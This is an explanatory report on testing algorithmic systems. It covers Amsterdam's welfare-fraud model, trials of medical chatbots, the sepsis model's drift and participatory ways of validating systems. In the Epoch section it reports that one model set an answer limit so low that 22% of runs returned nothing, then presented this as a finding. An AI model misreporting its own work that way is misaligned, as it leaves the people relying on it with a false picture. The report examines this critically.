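The best-supported explanation concerns the number of flags. More than half of the cases in the training data were labeled "investigation-worthy", because they came from past investigations, and caseworkers had mostly investigated people they already suspected. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27. If half of the training cases were positive but only 7% of real applicants are, the corrected odds are 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%. A cut-off that looked like "more likely than not" would then flag anyone with at least that chance of a problem. The calculation assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities for the training data and that 7% is the true share of problem cases, although it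 is really the share that caseworkers picked out. The result still fits Lighthouse Reports' finding that false positives became much more common relative to false negatives in the pilot. The journalists concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

Raising the threshold would not necessarily have fixed the bias. Each group's false positive share depends on the threshold, so the city would have needed a new fairness test at the higher threshold.

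The labels were another weakness. The city admitted that deciding what was "investigation-worthy" left room for subjective judgement, so two investigators might have labelled the same application differently. This affects the test as well as the training, because the city counted a flag as wrong when its own experts disagreed with it. Nobody has measured how much the judgements varied, so we can't tell how much of the failure this variation explains.

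The reversal is the hardest part to explain. The city had reweighted the model to make it more lenient towards non-Western applicants and stricter towards Western ones, and this may have gone too far once the mix of applicants changed. But the gap between men and women reversed too, although the city had made no adjustment for sex. That could have been a side effect of the new weights, a change in who applied, or chance. Lighthouse Reports describes the reversal by comparing the original model on the old applications with the adjusted model on the new ones, so both the model and the applicants changed. Running both versions on the pilot applications is a cleaner test. The city did return totals for both versions on all three sets of data, but the journalists name no cause.

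The mismatch in the training data and the subjectivity of the labels are established, and the low threshold is a strong inference, but it is a guess that any of them caused the bias to reverse.

### Was the trade-off guaranteed?

After reweighting, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls this "mathematically guaranteed". It argues that when base rates differ, reducing bias as measured by the false positive rate always increases bias as measured by the false discovery rate, statistical parity, or both.

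The incompatibility theorem rules out making the false positive, false negative and false discovery rates all equal across groups at once, but leaves open whether all three gaps can shrink together.

They can, as the first model's own figures show. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, that model correctly flagged 209 and wrongly flagged 137. Imagine a better version that correctly flags 50 more of them and wrongly flags 5 more, with no change for non-Dutch applicants:

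| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 12.9 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 17.1 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 2.1 |

Every gap shrinks because the model has become better at finding Dutch applicants with real problems. To improve the model this way, the city would have needed more informative inputs or better labels, and it may not have had either.

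The theorem doesn't cover the city's chosen measure. If the model had flagged 34.58% of each group and wrongly flagged 13.70% of each, the groups would have had equal flagging, equal false positive shares and equal false discovery rates, despite their different base rates. But only about 60% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been right, which the city could have achieved by picking non-Dutch applicants at random.

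Reweighting was still likely to produce the result Lighthouse Reports observed. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already correct more often than flags on Dutch applicants. If a developer makes the model flag fewer non-Dutch applicants without giving it new information, the remaining flags will usually be even more accurate, while the extra flags on Dutch applicants will tend to be less accurate. This widens the gap in false discovery rates. That is a good reason to expect a trade-off, but a team that believes the trade-off is guaranteed may stop looking for better data.

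### The objection that no bias test could answer

In late 2021 the city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The Council objected to inputs such as age, and the developers removed some of them. But in March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop the project altogether. It wrote that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate". It also complained of a lack of transparency and democratic control.

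The city did have an answer about proportionality. In the Algorithm Register, it argued that a more accurate model would mean fewer needless investigations. But this compares the model with caseworkers, while the Council was comparing the intrusion into everyone's data with the size of the problem. Even a model with identical error rates for every group would have processed the personal data of all applicants to find a small minority. Whether that is acceptable is a political question, and the city went ahead with its tests without settling it. (The 3% also can't be set directly against the 47% and 60% in the test data, since many applications that warrant investigation contain mistakes rather than fraud.)

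Supporters of the project replied that the caseworkers were biased as well. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it was a decision to return to a process with its own bias. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the city removed discrimination by switching off the model, but it is less effective against the Council, whose longtime member Anke van der Vliet said the group had always considered the existing system discriminatory. The Council's members wanted both caseworkers and models to treat applicants with less suspicion.

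In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the local court of audit, the city's executive agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter drafted for the city council in 2024, describes a plan to add random checks to the ones staff already make when something looks suspicious. With enough random checks, the city could estimate how often each group's applications really contain problems, which neither Smart Check's developers nor the auditors at DUO could do.

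## Does a system that tests well alone work well in use?

A system that tests well alone often doesn't work well in use. A test of the model alone leaves out what people tell it, whether they follow its answers, and what their organisation does with the output. For example, Amsterdam's Smart Check did worse in its pilot than in the city's own tests. The evidence from medicine is better because researchers there have run randomised trials.

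### Chatbots and the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to decide what to do about medical symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

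The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used an internet search or their own knowledge. Everyone chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers.

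The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which implies a rate of at most 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, which was 43% of the time overall.

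The middle column shows that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Participants also often didn't name a condition that the model had mentioned. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants named, 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

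The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were old by the time the trial came out in 2026. They call their results a lower bound on performance, but doubt that better medical knowledge alone would help users much.

### Newer models and trained users

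Current models still depend on what the user tells them. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well six frontier models judged how urgently patients needed care. Rewriting structured cases as free text lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 84.7% for cases with objective medical data, and from 76.9% to 72.6% for cases with symptoms only. Missing data therefore seems to matter more than wording, though the two sets of cases may differ in other ways.

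Doctors fill such gaps by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. The paper argues that benchmarks skip history-taking because their cases arrive already formulated.

Users with medical training can benefit greatly. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model were correct and none of the others were. Medical students can tell which details matter and which suggestions are plausible, which probably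 explains much of the contrast with the public.

But training doesn't protect people from a model's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions answered 16 questions each. The researchers did not tell them that the model's answer or citations were wrong on some questions. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when it was wrong. Such a tool helps if it corrects more wrong answers than it introduces, so its net effect at another hospital depends on how often the model is wrong there.

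### What a field trial has to get right

All these studies used invented or selected cases. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, ran a field trial on real cases, using a GPT-4o tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' decisions for errors during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), by staff of Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

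A trial then measured patient outcomes. According to the medical news site ReachMD, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians' notes and recommendations improved but short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, according to ReachMD.

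This doesn't rule out an effect on patients. If the two groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more, and allowing for patients who shared a clinician would widen it. To detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that detecting modest gains would take more than 100,000 patients. The tool may still help individuals. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician in Nairobi who credits it with helping her catch an infant's heart defect.

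The choice of outcome therefore matters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or wordy text alone. Better notes are useful, but a reviewer might give a better-written note a higher mark even when the treatment was the same. Measuring patient outcomes avoids this problem but requires far more patients.

A trial also needs a realistic comparison group. Bean's control group could search the internet, so the trial showed whether a chatbot improved on what people already do. A control group with no help would have made the chatbots look better. Conversely, a trial can understate a tool's benefit if people in the control group use AI without permission. Suppose a tool raises the share of correct decisions from 40% to 60%, but 30% of the control group secretly use it. The control group then scores 46%,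 and the trial measures a gain of 14 points instead of 20.

Effects can also spill over between groups. A clinician who learns something from the tool in the morning may use it on a patient without the tool in the afternoon. The Kenyan researchers avoided this by randomising clinicians rather than patients, although colleagues can still talk to each other. Randomising in clusters has a cost, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The effective sample size is

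n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of patients, m is the number per clinician, and ρ is the correlation between patients of the same clinician. With 9,691 patients and about 94 per clinician, a correlation of just 0.01 would reduce the effective sample to about 5,000.

Finally, the supplier may update the model during the trial, in which case the result is an average over two versions, one of which is no longer available. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version for the whole trial, which is called pinning. But the result may then describe an outdated model, as it did for Bean's trial and the Kenyan one. Researchers can't fully avoid this, so the guidelines advise them to state exactly which model, users, task and setting a finding is meant to cover.

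### Cheaper substitutes

Trials are slow, so developers would like to predict their results from quicker tests. Bean and colleagues tried two. They first gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. The scenarios that were hard for simulated patients also differed from those that were hard for people.

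Another option is to give a model real work and grade it by hand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried this with its own work. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Each had one attempt per task and about as much context as a new employee. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements Epoch has for its employees' work.

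*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including new versions of the two leaders. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although they roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. A buyer relying on the index would have had no reason to expect this gap. None of the six models met the standard for employees.

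If the November test was about as small as the October one, a few tasks could account for much of the 17 points. The test also measures what one organisation values. But hand grading can reveal mistakes that automatic scoring may miss. In October, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit in an experiment so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented this as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues point out that a task at 65% has still failed, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. Since the models worked without human help, the test doesn't measure how well employees would find and fix them.

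### When staff filter the output

In many organisations, several people handle a model's output before it affects anyone. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited this whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022. When an employer sends a vacancy, an analyst at the agency chooses search terms and filters. TalentClue, a commercial platform, returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist for the employer.

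Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. (The agency doesn't systematically collect results from employers, so the hiring figure may be incomplete.) But the shortlists were less equal for full-time and better-paid jobs:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
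| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

The audit can partly show where disparities arose. Vacancies matched to women had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors. This disparity existed before the analysts picked their shortlists. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted, so that disparity arose after the platform returned its matches.

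However, the audit can't show whether the platform's algorithm caused any of the disparities. The salary gap could come from TalentClue's ranking, the analysts' search terms or the candidates themselves. TalentClue doesn't disclose how it matches people, and nobody recorded the search terms or the profiles that the platform left out. Analysts could also filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded how often they did. The drop in shortlisting could reflect analysts' judgement or differences in candidates' experience, which the data don't include. If the agency had kept its searches, an auditor could rerun them, changing only the candidates' sex.

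### Looking for bad interactions before release

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to look for such problems before anyone uses a system. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed it because accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as specified. Leveson and John Thomas describe four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). For a medical chatbot, they might go like this:

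1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. The loss is a death from a treatable condition, and the hazard is that someone who needs emergency care stays at home.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. The chatbot advises the user, and the user's messages are its only information about the symptoms. The company writes the chatbot's instructions and receives users' ratings.
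3. List the unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because it is missing, because it is wrong in that situation, because it comes at the wrong time, or because it stops too soon or goes on too long. The chatbot might fail to recommend an ambulance, recommend rest instead, recommend the ambulance only after ten questions, or drop the recommendation when the user adds a detail.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could happen. A user doesn't mention that a headache came on suddenly, not knowing that this matters. The chatbot doesn't ask and recommends rest. The user is relieved and gives it five stars, so the company sees no problem.

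In STPA, the analysts then add a constraint to the specification to prevent this failure of interaction, such as "ask how quickly a headache began before recommending rest". A tester can check whether the system follows it.

Bean's transcripts suggest that such an analysis would find real problems. In two of the 30 conversations, the model first gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. But STPA doesn't show how often a failure will happen, and analysts can fail to think of some scenarios. STPA is most useful for deciding what a later trial should measure.

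### How long a result lasts

A test result can fail to hold at a new site, even if the software is unchanged. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of alerts were correct.

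When the researchers included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80. The model was therefore much better at recognising sepsis that had already started than at giving early warning, which was the reason to buy it. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold would change the number of alerts but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

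Even if a model's error rates stay the same, it can be less useful at another hospital. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of the Michigan hospital stays. At a hospital where it occurs in 2% of stays, only about 4% of alerts would be correct with the same error rates.

Distribution shift can also happen over time. When COVID-19 arrived, many more patients had a fever without bacterial sepsis, and the Michigan hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. Another study by Wong's group covered 24 hospitals around the time of their first COVID-19 cases. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

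A hospital can spot this kind of shift quickly by counting alerts each day. The count doesn't show whether the alerts are right, and the patient records that would show this come later and can mislead. If an alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics in time and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. One solution is to run the model silently for a while, recording its scores without showing them to staff.

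Other shifts are gradual. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. The overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which explains part of the fall but would alone have left a gap of more than 3 points. An audit in either year would have been misleading about the other, so Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits.

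Updates to a model are easier to notice but may be frequent. Epoch's two leaders were tied in October, and their successors were 17 points apart in November. Nobody can run a new randomised trial for every version, so it is more practical to run the old and new versions on the same recent cases after each update, and to repeat tests with people when the update changes how the system asks questions or presents its answers. The organisation should also test again when it changes the threshold, the staff's instructions or the group of people it serves, or when a monitored figure leaves a range set in advance. Because some shifts don't show up in monitoring, it also needs a fixed date for the next test.

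Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training accounts for some differences between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital its own version of the model, which nobody has tested anywhere else.

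## What can the people affected check that developers cannot?

The people affected can check whether a system does what they need, because they know things about their lives that the developers' data leaves out. A tenant who skips meals to pay her rent knows she needs help, even if the housing association's ledger doesn't show it. But she can't check the system's false positive rate, because she sees only her own case.

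Stakeholder-facing validation is any check in which the people affected take part. They can do four different jobs. Tenants could set requirements, for example by deciding whether the association should look for people who are short of money or people who would benefit from advice. They could judge whether a measure such as rent arrears captures need. They could find failures, such as advisers who only call during working hours. Finally, they could decide whether the association should score tenants at all. An organisation that has asked people to help with only one of these jobs can't claim to have done the others.

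### Setting the requirements

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people build part of a specification themselves. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The non-profit wanted an algorithm to spread the food more evenly, but it was unclear how far volunteers should drive to reach poorer areas.

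The method had five steps:

1. The researchers drew on earlier interviews to choose eight factors, including travel time, poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organisation's last donation.
2. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. A program learned from the answers how much weight the person gave each factor.
3. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, with points for each factor.
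4. Those who had made both models compared them on new questions and chose the one that best matched their beliefs.
5. For each donation, everyone's models ranked the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings using the Borda rule. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none.

Participants thought that some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Such weights can decide the outcome, as in this invented example:

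| Group | Votes | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry | Shelter | School |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Shelter | School | Pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry | Shelter | School |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter | Pantry | School |

The pantry beats the shelter 141 points to 135, although the recipient organisations ranked the pantry last. If each group had 25 votes, the shelter would win 150 to 125.

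Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The median recipient organisation got four donations, compared with two under the staff's choices. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas than the staff did, and the median trip fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. It scored 42 on the Gini index, compared with 68 for the staff (0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations, and 100 means one gets them all). But choosing recipients at random scored 32, so the more even distribution doesn't show that the participants' views helped. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because random choice didn't produce it. The study didn't test whether developers working alone might have designed an equally good algorithm.

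The exercise corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers would care most about short drives. Some volunteers gave the recipients' needs equal weight. But the requirements that come out of a workshop also depend partly on how the researchers ask. For example, one staff member emphasised travel time when choosing between pairs of recipients, but income and poverty when writing a scoring rule.

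### Judging the measure

People can also judge whether a fairness measure captures what they mean by "fair". Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, recruited 30 people without AI expertise and showed them a model that predicts whether loan applicants are good credit risks. Participants first chose and ranked the features, such as age, on which the model should not discriminate. For each feature, they then picked one of eight fairness definitions or made up their own, and set the maximum unfairness they would accept, after which they could change their ranking. The researchers didn't tell participants how the model would rate them, because people tend to think a system is fairer when it favours them.

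Experts who use this dataset often check only age, sex and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The 26 participants in the analysis chose about six features each, and 15 of them included whether the applicant had given a telephone number. Nobody chose statistical parity, one of the fairness definitions experts use most. The most popular choice was the strict version of individual fairness, in which changing the feature alone never changes the decision. Participants also made up their own definitions 28 times, mostly by combining existing ones. An earlier crowd study, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), assumed that at least one existing formula represents people's judgement well, so it couldn't discover that people want something else.

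Participants also set strict limits, mostly below 6%, whereas experts commonly accept 10% or 20%. But participants didn't have to give up anything in return, such as cheaper loans. Strict limits are hard to verify without large samples. With approval rates of about 70%, measuring the gap between two groups to within 3 percentage points would take about 1,800 people in each.

Luo and colleagues left four of the 30 people out of the analysis because those four cared about what information the model used rather than its results for different groups. Excluding them made sense for a study of fairness in outcomes, but if a bank were validating a real model, those four would be telling it that the specification was wrong.

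### Finding failures

In a user-led audit, people look for failures in a system they use, and may notice harms that the developers never thought to test for. A crowd audit recruits many people to examine a system's behaviour, whether or not they use it. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a crowd to decide which of several hundred disparities most needed attention.

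To find the disparities automatically, the researchers had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, write everyday scenarios with two reasonable choices, then play 20 characters from each of several social groups. In one scenario, only 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while every character from the other political groups did. The size of a disparity is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, here 75 percentage points. The search produced 506 cases with a statistically significant disparity, but it doesn't show how common such bias is, because the program rewrote many scenarios that had shown no disparity and tried again.

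Next, 500 US adults saw pairs drawn from 306 of these cases and chose which case in each pair deserved priority for review. The researchers turned their 8,010 choices into a ranking.

The cases people cared about mostly weren't the ones with the largest numbers. For political ideology, the correlation between a disparity's size and its priority was 0.26, so size accounted for about 7% of the variation. For race and gender the correlations were 0.04 and 0.06, which is close to nothing. Participants gave more priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases where every character in a group made the same choice. (Size might have mattered more if the study had included very small disparities, but the researchers had already screened those out. They had also told participants that every disparity was statistically significant.)

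An auditor who ranks problems only by size could therefore miss what the public finds most worrying. But the crowd also overlooked problems, and some participants checked the model against their own stereotypes. In one case, every non-binary character made its own name tag instead of taking a printed one. The case ranked 276th of 306, and one participant found the behaviour "believable". Another participant rejected a result in which men called caregivers more often than women did, because women are "more attentive to children's needs".

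The crowd also wasn't a sample of the people portrayed. Alexander and colleagues recommend deliberately including those communities and using crowd rankings to guide further investigation rather than to decide what is harmful.

### Accepting or refusing the system

The decision to accept a system is only meaningful if people can also refuse it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) describes a city ordinance in Oakland, California, under which the nine volunteers on the Privacy Advisory Commission review each new surveillance technology and make a recommendation before the city acquires it. The City Council must consider that recommendation, and may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safeguarded.

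Oakland's commission can't veto anything, but the law requires the council to get its advice. That gives it a stronger position than Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advised the city to stop the welfare model, advice the city did not follow. But Oakland's commissioners had no full-time staff to gather information, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by not providing documents the commission had requested. Even when the law requires their advice, reviewers can't properly judge a system without the documents.

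Dobbe and colleagues want people to be able to dissent while developers design, train and deploy a system, and they want not building the system to remain an option if the disagreement persists. After deployment, they want users to be able to stop using it or demand changes. Being able to demand changes is especially important for people who depend on welfare, because they can't realistically leave.

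### What a trust survey shows

A survey showing that people trust a system doesn't validate the system, because they may trust it for reasons unrelated to how well it works. One food donor in Lee's study considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. A volunteer also thought the algorithm was fair but trusted the non-profit less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access. Neither reaction shows whether the algorithm sends food to the right places.

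A survey shows how willing people say they are to rely on a system, and whether some groups are less willing than others. If tenants in North trust the debt-advice model far less than tenants in South do, the housing association has a reason to find out why. Surveys leave out people who have already stopped using the system, unless researchers make an effort to find them.

Repeated surveys can also show whether people's trust responds to evidence. Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, suggests following people for weeks or months and recording how often they complain or override the system. Complaints may fall because the system has improved or because people have given up. Researchers could test the survey itself by showing some participants a deliberately worse version of the system. If those participants trusted it just as much, researchers could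 learn little about the system's quality from the survey.

### Participatory verification

A system can pass formal checks that don't address people's concerns. Salehi Fathabadi calls this "certification theatre" and proposes "participatory verification", which combines workshops with formal methods. Participants first explain what matters to them. Specialists translate this into mathematical constraints, and the participants check the translation. Everyone then works out what to do when the constraints conflict. A verifier checks whether a model of the system satisfies the constraints, and the specialists explain the result and its assumptions in ordinary language.

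In an example about self-driving cars at a junction, one constraint is roughly:

G(pedestrian present → pedestrian safety has priority over traffic flow)

G means "at all times" and the arrow means "implies". The group would still have to define "priority", including whether every car must stop for someone who is standing near the kerb but not crossing.

Other constraints in the example are harder to check. One requires every routing decision to come with a "comprehensible" explanation. A verifier can confirm that the system has labelled an explanation comprehensible, but only a test with people can show whether they understand it. Another requires a car's trust in the traffic signals to adapt "eventually" after new evidence about them. It sets no deadline, so a car that took ten years to adapt would satisfy the formula.

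Participatory verification is only a proposal. Salehi Fathabadi illustrates it with the junction but reports no implementation or test, so there is no evidence that it works at scale. The workshops would probably involve a few representatives, while a real system may have millions of users with conflicting values. The method's main attraction is that the people affected help decide what a word like "safe" means before anyone proves anything about it.

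### Who takes part, and when

Critics object that participants often don't represent the people affected. Lee's study began with 23 participants, 15 of whom completed all the individual sessions. All but one were white, and none took part as someone who eats the donated food. The researchers explained that the non-profit had no contact details for the people who eat the food, and that these people generally knew little about how the non-profit operated. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The researchers planned to include the people themselves in later work.

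How representative the participants need to be depends on what they are asked to do. A single tenant, however unusual, can show that the debt adviser's letters are unreadable on a phone. One person can also point out a missing requirement. But a few volunteers can't show how common a problem is, or accept a system on behalf of everyone else. For those purposes, the organisation needs a representative sample or a body with a legitimate claim to speak for the people affected.

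Another objection is that organisations consult people too late. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers on "participatory AI" and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most projects asked people about particular settings and didn't let them make key design decisions. Late consultation can still find failures, but it can't show that people accept the system if they never had the option of stopping it.

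Organisations can also use consultation as publicity. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials use a model to score families for risk when someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect. The county's FAQ mentions six community meetings about the project. Pandey and Saxena found that the participants named in an official evaluation were mostly professionals, such as caseworkers and service providers. None of the official documents they studied mentions affected families as participants. Families may still have taken part, since the study covers documents rather than the meetings. But a reader who sees only the number of meetings might well assume that families were consulted.

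In Detroit, the public record does include residents and civil-rights groups who spoke against police use of facial recognition. The City Council renewed the contract in 2020 anyway. Elected councillors may overrule objectors, but the city can't then cite the hearings as evidence that the objectors approved. Pandey and Saxena argue that official records generally filter out the objections that would most limit an institution's power. Three cases chosen to illustrate this claim can't show how widely it holds.

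An organisation can partly remedy this by publishing what people asked for, what it changed and why it rejected the rest. That record can also show when consultation is wasting people's time. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can cause "participation fatigue". The Detroit campaigner Tawana Petty described being "beyond exhausted" after years of organising.

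### Reporting disagreement

People affected by a system often disagree about it. When different participants in Alexander's study saw the same pair of cases, they chose the same one only 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. But the combined ranking had more structure than chance would produce. It put 70 cases clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

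People who disagree can negotiate. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without an AI background first stated their own preferences among fairness measures for a credit model, then met in teams to agree on a choice. Luo and colleagues warn that such negotiations can reach deadlock and are hard to run with many people. A team that reports only its final choice can also hide a minority's objection.

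An average can also hide disagreement. If 100 tenants rate a system's fairness from 1 to 5, the average is 3 whether everyone chooses 3 or half choose 1 and half choose 5. Similarly, if 90% of people approve of a system, the other 10% could be scattered individuals with doubts, or they could include every wheelchair user. Johnson therefore wants evaluators to report distributions rather than single verdicts, and criticises a 2022 OpenAI chart that reduced many people's preferences to one "win rate".

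An organisation can publish the full spread of answers, break them down by group and attach the reasons of those who disagree. Lee's food-donation tool did part of this by showing staff how each group ranked a recipient as well as the combined score. Several participants also wanted to see each group's first choice, because the tool's top 12 often left it out. The crowd audit's explanations also showed disagreement that a rank alone would not. In the case ranked 29th, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an alarm when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant considered this a stereotype and another thought it realistic.

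Better reporting can't help if the questions were too narrow. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* argues, using the example of algorithms that assign pupils to schools, that collecting individual preferences may get in the way of social justice. For instance, parents who rank the schools on offer can't use the ranking to say that all the schools nearby need more money. An organisation should therefore also let people reject the options or the question.

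### Has participation changed anything?

There is some evidence that participation changes systems, but very little that it improves people's lives. In Lee's study, the participants' models determined how the algorithm ranked recipients. But the reported improvements came from a simulation on past donations, and the researchers had not yet put the algorithm into use. *Co-designing algorithms for governance* reports that knowledge from the field changed an algorithm for managing refugee-camp supplies, including its data and training. It was still unclear whether this served the camps better.

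Political pressure has changed some rules. Community organising led to Oakland's commission, and years of campaigning in Detroit led to a 2021 ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. But the ordinance makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define themselves. Neither example shows that consultation alone would have changed the rules, because these campaigners organised outside the official process.

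*The Right to AI* suggests comparing participatory systems with non-participatory ones. For food donations, developers could design one algorithm by themselves and another with donors, volunteers and the people who eat the food. Researchers could then randomly assign each day's donations to one of the two algorithms and measure how much food spoiled and whether people got food they could use.

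## How can a claim of accountability be checked?

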